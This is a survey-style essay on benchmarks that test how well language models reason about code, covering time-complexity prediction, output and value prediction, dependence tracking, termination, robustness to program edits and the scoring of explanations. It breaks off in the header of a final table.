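*CodeWalk*, from October 2026, has the most recent scores for complexity prediction. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol correctly classified 68.8% of 80 single Python programs from CodeComplex, Kimi-K3 63.8% and the small model Qwen3.5-9B 53.8%. The prompt briefly defined n and told the models to return only the label. GPT-5.6-Sol's lead over Kimi-K3 is four programs, so it could easily be chance.

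The following table collects accuracies on CodeComplex programs for models without fine-tuning. The Copilot figure is for the forerunner dataset.

| Model | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45.4% | |
| GPT-4, February 2024 | 59.9% | 53.7% |
| GPT-4, five-shot prompt | 64.0% | 53.0% |
| GPT-4o | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| o4-mini | 65.1% | 62.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | | 63.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | | 68.8% |

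The Python scores rose by only about 15 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6-Sol. Yet in the same *CodeWalk* experiments, GPT-5.6-Sol repaired all 200 single bugs and completed 94 of 100 proofs that Rust functions meet their specifications. The proofs required it to state what stays true on every pass of a loop. Those tasks were easier in one respect, because the model could run tests or get feedback from a proof checker. Still, such a model seems unlikely to misjudge the loops in 31% of short contest programs. Wrong labels, unstated conventions and missing problem descriptions probably explain part of the shortfall, and an expert review of the 25 programs it got wrong would show how much.

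Accuracy fell when *CodeWalk* linked functions into chains:

| Functions in the chain | GPT-5.6-Sol | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.8% | 63.8% | 53.8% |
| 2 | 65.0% | 60.0% | 3.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% | 48.8% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 35.0% | 38.8% | 1.3% |

The benchmark discards chains whose answer is just the complexity class of the slowest function, so a model has to work out how input sizes change along the chain. But Qwen3.5-9B's score collapsed because it almost always ran out of time before answering.

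The one chain that *CodeWalk* prints casts doubt on the reference answers. Its first function computes a number, its second compares that number with the entries of a table, and its reference answer is "quadratic". For any number, some table makes the second function take its maximum number of steps, so the chain is exactly as slow as its slower function and the rule should have discarded it. Either one of the original labels or the calculation that combines them is therefore wrong. If such errors are common, they could explain some of the decline, because a longer chain has more places for them to occur.

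These prediction scores come from older models, so they reveal little about the limits of the strongest current ones. *PerfArena* (November 2026) includes GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, but it compares how fast their programs run. In pairwise comparisons on one set of contest problems, GPT-6 Astra's code was faster with a probability of 62%, and Claude's with 58%. One program can run faster than another in the same complexity class, so these results don't show how well either model predicts complexity.

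### The hardest classes and programs

Copilot's errors are a useful starting point because Siddiq and colleagues published the count for every pair of classes.

| Correct class | Programs | Right | Most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| O(1) | 106 | 49 | Linear (41) |
| O(log n) | 117 | 27 | Linear (54) |
| O(n) | 102 | 71 | Quadratic (13) |
| O(n log n) | 103 | 69 | Linear (26) |
| O(n²) | 112 | 55 | O(n log n) (28) |
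| O(n³) | 114 | 19 | Quadratic (57) |
| Exponential | 114 | 57 | Quadratic (33) |

In most of the common errors, the predicted class grows too slowly. Logarithmic programs are the main exception, and later models had trouble with them too. Baik and colleagues found that this class caused the most errors. The functions f and g show why, since their loops differ in a single assignment. In the MEC3O experiments, debate with majority voting often confused O(log n) and O(n log n) with neighbouring classes. The specialists improved accuracy on both classes by more than 10%.

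Copilot misclassified 28 quadratic programs as O(n log n) but made the reverse error only 6 times. Perhaps it relied on the presence of a call to a sorting function without accounting for slower code elsewhere, though the counts alone aren't enough to confirm this.

Cubic programs remained difficult in 2025, and MEC3O still confused some of them with quadratic ones. UniXcoder trained with TCProF often classified quadratic Python programs as linear. Hahn and colleagues explain that the model has to work out which loops depend on the input size.

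Exponential growth in running time often comes from a function that calls itself several times or from trying every subset of the input. Neither requires deeply nested loops. Copilot correctly labelled half of the exponential programs and never gave the answer "exponential" to any other program, so it seems to have recognised only some typical cases.

Long programs were also harder, at least for the small language models that Baik and colleagues trained. The simple classifiers, which have no input limit, handled programs of more than 512 tokens better. Cubic programs in CodeComplex tend to be longer than constant-time ones, so isolating the effect of length would require comparing short and long programs within each class.

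Some models score higher on Java and others on Python. GPT-4o was about ten points more accurate on Java, which Baik and colleagues attribute to Python's compact ways of writing loops. UniXcoder trained with TCProF was 16 points more accurate on Python. The Java and Python halves of CodeComplex contain different problems, so the gaps may have more to do with the problems than with the languages.

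## Benchmarks that ask for other program properties

A wrong complexity class doesn't show where a model's analysis failed. The model may have miscounted a loop's iterations, overlooked the cost of a library call or measured n differently from the annotators. Other benchmarks test such steps one at a time, and their labels are usually more certain.

### Six questions about one program

Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings*, discuss a contest program that does the same as this shorter version for positive a and b:

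```python
a, b = [int(word) for word in input().split()]
h = s = 0
for _ in range(a):
    h += 1
    s += 1
while s >= b:
    h += 1
    s = s - b + 1
print(h)
```

| Question | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| What does it print for a = 54 and b = 3? | 80 | One run |
| How many passes does the second loop make on that input? | 26 | One run |
| Does the second loop start for a = 80 and b = 970? | No | One run |
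| Can b affect the number printed? | Yes | Following values through the code |
| Does it stop for all positive a and b? | No | An argument about b = 1 |
| How does its running time grow if b is at least 2? | Linearly in a | An argument about all inputs |

The first three answers concern one input, so running the program reveals them, as long as it behaves the same way every time. A debugger can also check whether two pointers, which are variables common in C that hold memory addresses, refer to the same memory by pausing the program and comparing the addresses.

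If b is 1, the line `s = s - b + 1` leaves s unchanged, so the second loop never ends. If b is at least 2, each pass lowers s by at least 1, and the two loops together make fewer than 2a passes. This argument proves that the program stops when b is at least 2 and gives an upper bound on its running time. A complexity label also needs evidence that the bound is tight and a decision about what n measures. Termination labels are easier to trust because they need neither, even though no procedure can decide termination for every program.

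### Predicting the output of short functions

CRUXEval, from 2024, has 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines that a language model wrote. The tested model predicts the output for a given input, or finds an input that produces a given output. *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the builders kept only functions that an undergraduate-level programmer could work out in their head.

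The test can give evidence of reasoning only if the model can't run the code. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), the model GLM 5.2, working as an agent that could execute programs, solved all 1,600 tasks.

CWM, the Meta model trained on execution traces, predicts 85.0% of the outputs correctly without running the code, according to *Debugging code world models* (2026). Text strings account for 73% of its wrong predictions but only 46% of the outputs. One wrong character makes a string output wrong, but it is usually irrelevant to how long the program runs.

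A model that gets better at following a program also doesn't necessarily get better at other coding tasks. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8-billion-parameter version of CWM. Adding Python traces to its training raised its output prediction score from 44.6% to 73.9%, but left its score for fixing real software issues almost unchanged (18.6% before, 18.4% after).

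### CodeSense: values inside real programs

Roy, Chen and colleagues (2026) built *CodeSense* from functions in 744 real software projects. They ran the code and recorded each step with PySnooper for Python, GDB for C and JDB for Java. The labels come from the recorded variable values, memory addresses and paths through the program. The original paper, *CodeSense* (2025), gives a total of 4,495 samples, but the counts by task add up to 4,483.

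| Task | Samples | Languages | What the model predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 2,591 | Python, C | Values after a few consecutive statements |
| Statement | 1,030 | Python, C | The result of one statement |
| Function | 476 | Python, C, Java | The output or input of a whole function |
| Branch | 232 | Python | Whether the program takes a branch |
| Loop | 105 | Python | The number of iterations, or values during and after the loop |
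| Pointer | 49 | C | Whether two pointers hold the same address |

The team tested 14 models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several open models. Even on single-statement blocks, accuracy stayed below 30% in C and below 50% in Python. Calls to library functions were the hardest statements, and simple assignments such as `a = 3` were among the easiest. Models also had trouble tracking values in loops.

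The models did well on branches and pointers, but those questions have only two possible answers, so guessing gets about half of them right. There were 49 pointer questions, so a score of 70% would have a standard error of almost 7 percentage points.

CRUXEval is easier than CodeSense. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B scored 75% on CRUXEval and 37% on CodeSense, Qwen2.5-14B scored 52% and 27%, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 50% and 30%. Part of the gap probably comes from missing knowledge. A model that hasn't learned what a library function returns won't get the answer by reasoning carefully about the rest of the code. This would also explain why models built for reasoning had no significant advantage on single statements.

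Roy and colleagues found that models predicted approximate ranges better than exact values, provided the prompt included examples. Complexity prediction needs only an approximate count of steps, so scores for exact values may understate the skill it requires.

### From short programs to real code

Liu and colleagues compared short programs with real code in a single experiment. They collected 1,200 problems from four earlier benchmarks, including CRUXEval, and from widely used Python projects. Each problem consists of a method and the other methods it calls, and the correct values come from test runs.

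The team scored every problem on nine measures, such as the number of branches, the depth of nesting and the number of calls to outside libraries. A problem counts as more complex if it falls in the top quarter on at least six of them, and simpler if it falls in the bottom quarter on at least six. Each group has 600 problems. No problem from the four earlier benchmarks is in the more complex group.

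Five models were each tested in two versions, one of which reasoned less or had less training than the other. They answered 500 of the problems for inputs and outputs, and 200 for loops and branches. The table shows the percentage of problems with a completely correct answer.

| Task | All models, simpler | All models, more complex | Gemini 3 Pro, simpler | Gemini 3 Pro, more complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
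| Output | 72.3 | 36.1 | 78.4 | 44.4 |
| Input | 65.6 | 28.2 | 72.4 | 34.0 |
| Loop values | 41.1 | 20.2 | 54.0 | 26.0 |
| Branches | 71.5 | 22.9 | 80.0 | 30.0 |

The steep fall for branches comes partly from the scoring, since a method with many branches offers more chances for a mistake. With credit for each correct branch, the average still falls from 75.7% to 48.8%. Random guessing would average 50%, so the models' reasoning is probably not the only problem. The prompt requires one yes or no per branch, which is ambiguous when a branch inside a loop goes both ways.

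Real code also makes the answer harder to write down, because the output can be an object with many parts. When the team removed the description of the output's structure from the prompt, GPT-5-mini's score fell from 41.2% to 24.8% on the more complex problems but only from 75.2% to 73.2% on the simpler ones. Benchmarks that ask for a complexity class avoid this difficulty because the answer is a single word.

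The loop task is stricter than counting iterations, because the model must give the values the loop works with. In one published failure, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly worked out the number of passes, which alone would have been enough to judge the running time, but it started the loop variable at 1 instead of 2.

The program with a and b is a more encouraging example. The recorded input was 80 and 970, which makes the program print 80. When asked for an input that produces 80, four models answered 54 and 3, which is also correct. This is the first solution that a search through b = 2, 3 and so on would find, because the program always prints an odd number when b = 2. The models may have found it through such a search, which requires knowing how the number of passes depends on both inputs. They may instead have remembered it from the contest's tests.

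### Branch counts and running time

The first of the nine measures, cyclomatic complexity, sounds like time complexity but is unrelated to it. It counts the independent paths through a program's flow graph, where points are pieces of code and arrows show what can run next:

cyclomatic complexity = E − N + 2P

Cyclomatic complexity is E − N + 2P, where E is the number of arrows in a program's control-flow graph, N the number of points and P the number of separate parts. The function f, which subtracts 1 from n until n reaches 1, has four points (setup, loop test, loop body and return) and four arrows, so its cyclomatic complexity is 4 − 4 + 2 = 2. The function g, which halves n instead, has the same graph and therefore the same value, but f runs in linear time and g in logarithmic time. A function with ten `if` statements in a row has a value of 11 and can still run in constant time.

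*Complexity-Aware Evaluation of LLM Comprehension* (Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila, 2026) divided 300 Python functions into three bands by cyclomatic complexity and nesting depth. Two models predicted each function's output for one input. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 93.5 | 80.0 | 52.8 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 87.0 | 69.2 | 47.2 |

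The prompt allowed only the final value, so the models couldn't write out intermediate steps. A model that reasons before answering might lose less accuracy on the high band.

All 72 functions in the high band come from two sources, LeetCode and BigCodeBench-Hard, so either the source or the structure could explain the fall. The same sources also supply 22 functions in the medium band, so the published totals allow a rough check. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 must have got 17 of these right (77%), close to its 81% on the other medium functions, so structure seems to matter for this model. CodeLlama got 11 of the 22 right (50%), compared with 73% on the other medium functions and 47% on the high band, so the source may explain most of its fall. Both comparisons are uncertain because they use only 22 functions.

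There is also reason to be cautious about the absolute scores. CodeLlama got 76% on the 46 CRUXEval functions in this experiment, but a CodeLlama model of about the same size got 36.5% on 200 CRUXEval functions in *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026). The prompts differed, and chance alone is very unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points.

### Which values depend on which

To find out how often a loop runs, a reader has to know which variables control it. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *CORE*, test this with 12,553 questions about 180 functions in C/C++, Java and Python, all from programming contests. They distinguish three relations, which the program with a and b can illustrate:

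- Data dependence: the line `s = s - b + 1` uses b to compute s.
- Control dependence: the second loop's test decides whether the line `h += 1` below it runs.
- Information flow: b affects h through that test, although no line computes h from b.

Existing program analysers couldn't supply the labels, mainly because most of them work on a compiler's internal version of the code, and Xie and colleagues knew of no suitable one for Python. The team wrote a tool that proposed labels, and two authors checked each function, spending an average of 37 minutes per person. They agreed 87.5% of the time, and a third author settled the rest. The labels rest on human judgement, like those in CodeComplex.

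The paper's example C program shows how such a label can be wrong. The program reads numbers by calling `getint()` without arguments, and between calls it moves a pointer p through the input text. `getint()` almost certainly reads from where p points, so p determines the next number, which the program uses to compute a variable k. Yet the annotation lists that change to p as irrelevant to k. The program also shouldn't have qualified for the benchmark, because the selection rules exclude functions that rely on global variables or call non-library functions.

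The table shows results for four of the ten models on a smaller version of the benchmark. The first column is the F1 score for saying whether a dependence exists. Always answering "yes" would score about 64%. The second column shows how often the model gave a fully correct chain of dependences, and the third shows how often it listed every source of a value or line.

| Model | Yes or no (F1, %) | Correct chain (%) | Complete list (%) |
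|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.7 | 84.0 | 50.3 |
| o3 | 92.6 | 72.8 | 42.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.1 | 57.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 68.9 | 28.5 | 3.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's F1 dropped by 49.5% when the source came later in the code than the value it affected. Such backward dependences are typical of loops. In the program with a and b, the last line of the second loop changes s, and the test at the top of the loop uses s on the next pass. A model that misses this connection can't work out how many times the loop runs.

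### Whether a program stops

Sultan, Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs versus the Halting Problem*, asked five models whether C programs stop on every input. The 2,328 programs and their expected answers come from a competition for software verification tools. About 66% of the programs stop. Half of the programs are longer than roughly 6,000 tokens, far more than a typical contest solution.

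GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.98 for programs that stop and 0.97 for programs that don't. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason at length, scored 0.73 and 0.49. Always answering "stops" would score 0.79 and 0, so GPT-4o did worse than that on programs that stop, partly because it answered "unknown" 26% of the time.

A model that answered "doesn't stop" also had to describe an endless run as a graph of program states, which a verification tool then checked. Only 41.4% of GPT-5's correct "doesn't stop" answers came with a valid graph. Program length and the graph format both seem to contribute to this low rate. On 40 short programs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid graph 80% of the time. When it could instead state the condition for running forever, such as "b = 1", it was right 87% of the time.

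The benchmark doesn't require a proof for the answer "stops", although that proof is the closest to complexity analysis. It can use a quantity that falls on every pass, like s in the program with a and b, to show that a loop ends and to limit how often it runs. Still, GPT-5 made almost no errors on programs with ordinary loops, arrays and recursion, and had most of its trouble with programs that run several threads at once. The programs are public, so GPT-5 may have seen some of them, but Sultan and colleagues found that renaming functions and variables didn't affect performance. These results are fairly strong evidence that a 2025 model can reason about all of a program's inputs.

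### Which of these skills complexity prediction needs

A model can fail to predict a program's output and still analyse its complexity correctly. Take this loop:

```python
for i in range(n):
    x = (31 * x + 7) % 1009
```

Predicting the value of x after 100 passes through the loop normally takes 100 exact calculations, but seeing that the loop runs n times only requires reading the first line. Low scores on output prediction are therefore weak evidence that a model can't analyze time complexity, especially when the errors involve strings, complicated objects or unfamiliar library functions.

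Failures to follow the variables that control a loop are more serious. In `longest_run`, the number of passes depends on how the loops move `i` and `j`. A model that can't follow `i` and `j` on a short string has no sound basis for calling the function linear. If it still gives the right complexity class, it has probably relied on a surface feature or remembered the usual solution.

CWM's results show how hard it is to tell these cases apart across benchmarks. It scored highest on time complexity in its developers' comparison, but it got the loop values completely right in only 30% of the simpler problems that Liu and colleagues set. It may have counted passes correctly while getting the values wrong, or identified some complexity classes without counting.

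Asking both questions about the same programs would help separate the explanations. For each program, a benchmark could ask for the complexity class and for the number of inner-loop passes on specified slow inputs of size 10, 20 and 40. For a loop with quadratic growth, the count should roughly quadruple each time the size doubles. If a model answers "quadratic" but gives counts that only double, it didn't derive the class from those counts.

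## Testing for shortcuts by changing programs and checking explanations

Training a classifier only on surface features can show how well they predict time complexity. Sikka and colleagues reduced each CoRCoD program to 14 facts about its text, such as the number of loops, variables and `if` statements, the nesting depth, and whether it uses a hash map. Using these facts, a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, chose the right class for 74.3% of the programs. Baik and colleagues later tested a random forest on the same dataset, and it scored 68.8%. Always answering "linear" would score about 41%.

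Features are less informative on CodeComplex, where the best feature-based classifiers had a macro F1 of 44.4% on Java and 40.0% on Python. Both scores are still far above the 3.6% of a constant guess.

Part of this success may come from recognising groups of similar programs. The decision tree correctly labelled 68.8% of the quadratic Java programs but 15.2% of the linear ones. The quadratic programs come from 12 problems and the linear ones from 94, so the quadratic ones probably resemble each other more. Classifiers trained on counts also transfer poorly to other datasets. A random forest trained on CodeComplex scored 38.3% on CoRCoD, below the constant guess, even though CodeComplex includes about a third of CoRCoD's programs. Some of its mistakes may have been answers of "cubic" or "exponential", which are never correct on CoRCoD.

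ChatGPT 4.0 had a macro F1 of 60.6% on Java, 16 points above the decision tree. This lead is hard to interpret because two models can reach similar scores by getting different programs right. A language model's accuracy on only the programs that the decision tree gets wrong would be more informative.

### Guessing the cause of an error

When one of their trained models answered "exponential" for the program that always asks 61 questions, Baik and colleagues suspected that the cause was the program's bitwise operators, such as the one in `1 << i`, which computes 2ⁱ by shifting binary digits. They report that "about 56 of the codes" in CodeComplex that use such operators are exponential, which probably means 56%. Only 12% of all the Java programs are exponential, so the operators would be a useful clue. That makes the explanation plausible, but it doesn't show that the model used the clue.

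Baik and colleagues have less support for their guess about the modulo sign `%`, which gives the remainder of a division. A model answered "logarithmic" for a quadratic program that compares every pair of numbers and then prints "odd" or "even". They suspect that the model overlooked the comparisons and focused on the modulo sign, but they give no figures for how often this sign occurs in logarithmic programs.

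In a third case, a model answered "quadratic" for an exponential program, and they think it failed to account for a function that calls itself. Another possible cause is a large table called `dp`, which the program creates but the function never reads. Programmers customarily use that name for stored results in an efficient method called dynamic programming, so a model that took the table as a sign of an efficient method would make the same mistake.

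Editing the programs would test these guesses. If deleting the unused table changes the answer, the table mattered. In the odd-or-even program, changing `x % 2` to `x & 1` replaces the modulo sign with a bitwise operator but gives the same result for the numbers involved. If both guesses about operators are right, the answer should move from "logarithmic" towards "exponential". If it stays "logarithmic", the modulo sign probably wasn't the cause.

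### Edits that should and shouldn't change the answer

The following function takes a list sorted in increasing order and counts the index pairs `(i, j)` for which `a[i] + a[j]` is at most a given limit.

```python
def count_pairs(a, limit):
    total = 0
    j = len(a) - 1
    for i in range(len(a)):
        while j >= 0 and a[i] + a[j] > limit:
            j = j - 1
        total = total + j + 1
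    return total
```

The variable j starts at the end of the list and only decreases, so the inner loop runs at most n times in total and the function is linear. Moving the line `j = len(a) - 1` inside the `for` loop gives the same result for every sorted list but resets j on each pass. If every sum is above the limit, the edited function takes quadratic time, with 1,000,000 inner iterations for a list of 1,000 numbers, compared with 1,000 in the original.

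Both versions have the same lines in a different order. They have the same number of loops, variables and statements and the same nesting depth, so a classifier that uses only such counts must give both the same answer and get at least one wrong.

The next table adds a label-preserving change and a sorting step, and compares two shortcuts with an analysis that counts iterations.

| Version | Answer from counting nested loops | Answer from recalling the usual method | Answer from counting iterations (correct) |
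|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Quadratic | Linear | Linear |
| New variable names, `for` rewritten as `while` | Quadratic | Linear | Linear |
| `j = len(a) - 1` moved inside the loop | Quadratic | Linear | Quadratic |
| Original with `a = sorted(a)` added at the top | Quadratic | O(n log n) | O(n log n) |
| Line moved and sort added | Quadratic | O(n log n) | Quadratic |

Both shortcuts pass the label-preserving test because each gives the same answer in the top two rows. The label-changing test exposes both shortcuts if a model gets credit only when it classifies both the original and the version with the moved line correctly. All@1 similarly requires a correct answer for every solution to a problem.

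An edit's effect on time complexity also needs checking before the edit can serve as a test. Python sorts a list that is already in order in linear time, so adding `a = sorted(a)` changes the label only if the list can be in any order. Replacing `n = n - 1` with `n = n // 2` makes one loop logarithmic, but the program stays linear if another loop runs n times.

A model's answers to the same program can also vary at random. Suppose each try on a program has an independent 70% chance of being right. Two tries on the unedited program would differ in correctness 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. A change in correctness after an edit is therefore informative only if such changes happen more often than they do when the model is asked about the unedited program again.

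### Edits tried on complexity labels

Besides renaming variables and replacing inputs with constants, Sikka and colleagues randomly deleted elements such as `for` and `if` blocks from CoRCoD programs, each with a 10% probability. They expected most labels to stay the same. Their small syntax-tree classifier kept its correct answer for 88% or 89% of the programs, depending on how they encoded the tree, compared with 67% for a classifier that used counts.

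They take this as a sign of robustness. But deleting a loop can turn a quadratic program into a linear one, which should have changed the classifier's answer. Since it also rarely switched to O(1) when constants replaced the inputs, it may just have been insensitive to edits.

Baik and colleagues have mainly used changes that don't alter a program's time complexity to prepare data. For the first version of CodeComplex, they rewrote `for` loops as `while` loops and expanded Python's compact loop expressions to make the dataset more varied. They could have used the same rewrites to check whether a model's answers stay the same. They came closest to such a check when they compared accuracy before and after removing unused code, but they reported only averages, which don't show whether the answers for individual programs changed.

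### Five rewrites that keep the output the same

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine language models on predicting a program's output. They used 479 contest programs from the benchmark LiveCodeBench and the 800 short functions of CRUXEval, and made five kinds of edit:

- Give variables or functions random names, such as `eAJMfVcq`.
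- Mirror a comparison, so that `n % 2 == 0` becomes `0 == n % 2`.
- Swap the two branches of an `if` statement and negate its condition.
- Rewrite a `for` loop as a `while` loop.
- Unroll a loop, by stopping it one or two iterations early and copying those iterations below it.

For each kind of edit, they made up to two edited versions of each program and ran them to confirm that the outputs hadn't changed. Most of the models had up to five attempts, trying again when told that an answer was wrong. The table shows, for four of the models, the percentage of LiveCodeBench programs whose output each model predicted correctly.

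| Edit | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 62.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| New names | 46.8 | 76.6 | 98.5 | 68.1 |
| Mirrored comparison | 34.2 | 58.5 | 81.0 | 76.0 |
| Swapped branches | 30.1 | 50.7 | 78.3 | 71.4 |
| `for` to `while` | 34.4 | 49.1 | 72.4 | 55.3 |
| Unrolled loop | 9.4 | 18.4 | 29.0 | 29.6 |

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska conclude that even the strongest models are fragile, with performance drops of up to 70%. That figure refers to Gemini 3's drop of 70.4 percentage points after unrolling, not the share of answers that changed.

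Most of this fall probably comes from counting programs that couldn't be unrolled as failures. Unrolling needs a suitable `while` loop, which many programs don't have, and Orvalho and Kwiatkowska don't report how many programs each edit fitted. If only 30% had such a loop and the rest counted as failures, a perfect model would score 30%. The results fit this explanation closely. After unrolling, all nine models kept between 24% and 33% of their original scores, whether they had started at 33% or at 100%. On CRUXEval, the range was 25% to 32%. If the edit had confused the models, it would probably have hurt some of them much more than others.

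Renaming can be applied to almost every program, so its results are easier to interpret. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska also report how many programs a model got right only after the edit, so readers can calculate how many it newly got wrong. The figures are percentages of the LiveCodeBench programs.

| Model | Right before | Right after renaming | Newly right | Newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemCoder 7B | 48.0 | 62.4 | 23.6 | 9.2 |
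| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 62.6 | 76.6 | 19.8 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 97.1 | 98.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 0.0 | 31.9 |

SemCoder's result changed on about a third of the programs, and most of these changes were improvements. Random names are unlikely to make code easier to follow, so something else must explain the improvements. A program may have counted as right if the model succeeded on either of its two renamed versions, which would give the model an extra chance. Asking the model twice about the original program would show how much of the change comes from renaming.

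GPT-5.2 was almost unaffected. Unsuitable programs can't explain Gemini 3's loss, so it is much harder to dismiss. The model may have misread the renamed programs or failed for another reason, such as the five-minute time limit.

All five edits leave the complexity class unchanged, so the same method would work for complexity benchmarks. The scores are less applicable to those benchmarks, because output prediction depends on exact values.

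### Removing informative names

In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of renaming variables, functions and classes. They chose programs with many branches, 37 from the benchmark ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench, and had each model predict every output five times. The table gives average accuracy on LiveCodeBench in per cent.

| Names | GPT-4o | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
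|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9 | 99.3 | 99.3 | 80.2 |
| Placeholders such as `var1` | 75.5 | 94.5 | 98.6 | 65.3 |
| Look-alike strings | 68.7 | 88.4 | 91.8 | 56.4 |
| Terms from another field | 72.1 | 89.7 | 98.6 | 63.9 |
| Misleading names | 82.3 | 93.8 | 97.2 | 75.5 |

Le and colleagues conclude that models rely on names even when only the program's behaviour matters. But look-alike names hurt the performance of all four models more than misleading names did. If the models relied mainly on what names mean, misleading names should have hurt most. Look-alike names are hard to tell apart, so a model can lose track of which variable is which even if it ignores their meaning.

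Another experiment gives better evidence that names help models recall answers. Le and colleagues changed the programs' inputs so that the correct outputs also changed, then counted the programs for which a model still predicted the old output. GPT-4o did this for 13 LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, 5 with look-alike names and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the counts were 9, 5 and 3. DeepSeek V3 never did it on these programs. Le and colleagues excluded programs with only a few possible outputs, so these matches are unlikely to be chance.

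Renaming may still be a weak test for complexity benchmarks. When the team asked models to summarise programs, hiding the names lowered GPT-4o's score from 87.3 to 58.7 out of 100 on ClassEval classes, but only from 73.4 to 70.1 on LiveCodeBench. Variable names in the contest programs are typically about two characters long, so hiding them removes little information. A model that can still tell what a contest program does can also recall the usual complexity of that task.

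### The same obfuscated code for models and people

People also have trouble with altered code, so a model's falling accuracy on it is weaker evidence against reasoning. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions, in their original form and after four kinds of obfuscation.

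One kind, control-flow flattening, splits a program into numbered steps and puts them inside a loop that decides which step runs next. Here is a simple example:

```python
def digit_sum(text):
    step = 0
    while step < 2:
        if step == 0:
            total = 0
        else:
            for c in text:
                total = total + int(c)
        step = step + 1
    return total
```

The function has a loop inside a loop, but it is still linear because the outer loop always runs twice. Flattening the loops removes the nesting without changing the time complexity. For testing complexity prediction, this is more useful than renaming because it can show when a model bases its answer on the number of nested loops.

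The table shows the percentage of correct outputs.

| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened and renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.5 | 38.7 | 38.0 | 34.2 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8 | 64.2 | 51.8 | 57.0 | 56.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 |

From the original code to the hardest version, the students' scores fell by 23% and the DeepSeek model's by 12%. A drop this large therefore doesn't rule out working through the code. The students took longer once the names were gone, but flattening didn't slow them further. When the models answered correctly, their reasoning was somewhat longer on renamed and flattened code.

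Misleading names lowered the DeepSeek model's score by 12 points compared with uninformative names, but lowered the students' score by less than one point. The most experienced students scored higher with misleading names (55.6%) than on the original code (40.5%), but these percentages correspond to 15 right answers out of 27 and 17 out of 42, so the difference could easily be chance.

The four models trained to reason at length tended to fail on the same tasks as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47. For the other three models, the correlations were at most 0.10. A correlation doesn't prove that models and students use similar methods, because long or intricate functions can be hard for models and students alike even if their methods differ. All seven models have at most 8 billion parameters, and their scores are averages over 21 prompts, some of which limit how much a model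 can write before it answers.

### Right answers with flawed explanations

A model's explanation might show directly whether it analysed the program. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska had experts inspect the explanations for all correct LiveCodeBench predictions. The experts considered an explanation sound if it correctly described which steps the program takes and how its values change. Three experts judged each explanation without knowing which model wrote it, then resolved their disagreements.

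Llama 3.2 gave a flawed explanation for 55.1% of its correct predictions, compared with 50.0% for Mistral 7B, 10.3% for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. Llama 3.2 predicted 38.6% of the outputs correctly, so it was right with a flawed explanation on about 21% of all the programs.

The experts accepted some explanations that are wrong. In one example, a function checks whether a string consists of the first letters of the words "an" and "apple". The model GraniteCode first answered "True" for the string "a". After feedback that this was incorrect, it answered "False" and explained that the first letters are "an", although they are "aa". Only one other answer was possible, so GraniteCode could get it right from the feedback alone.

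In another example, Llama 3.2 counts the whole numbers from 1 to 3 and from 5 to 8. It omits 3 and lists only six numbers, but gives the correct total of seven. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska present both explanations as sound. If the experts accepted many others like these, the published shares understate how common flawed reasoning is, at least among answers that followed feedback.

Flawed explanations could be even more common among right answers about complexity, because a lucky guess is much more likely on a benchmark with seven classes than on a task whose answer can be any number or list. For example, a model might correctly classify the flattened `digit_sum` as linear but explain that its outer loop runs once for each digit, when that loop runs only twice.

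### Scoring explanations

Expert review is slow, so researchers would like to automate it. *Beyond Output Correctness* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeRQ-Bench, a benchmark for testing automatic judges of explanations. It contains 732 expert-labelled explanations from four tasks, none of which involves finding time complexity: writing functions, fixing problems in software projects, summarising code and detecting bugs.

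For the two tasks that the team added, summarising and bug detection, three experts separately labelled each explanation. They checked whether it showed an understanding of the task, analysed the code correctly, reached a justified conclusion and stayed consistent. Their agreement was very high (a kappa of 0.91 for summarising and 0.95 for bug detection), so experts can apply a shared standard to explanations, at least on these tasks.

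Automatic judges did much worse. The table shows the percentage of times a judge scored a correct explanation higher than an incorrect one, with ties counting as half. Random scores would give 50%.

| Judge | Writing functions | Fixing projects | Summarising | Detecting bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
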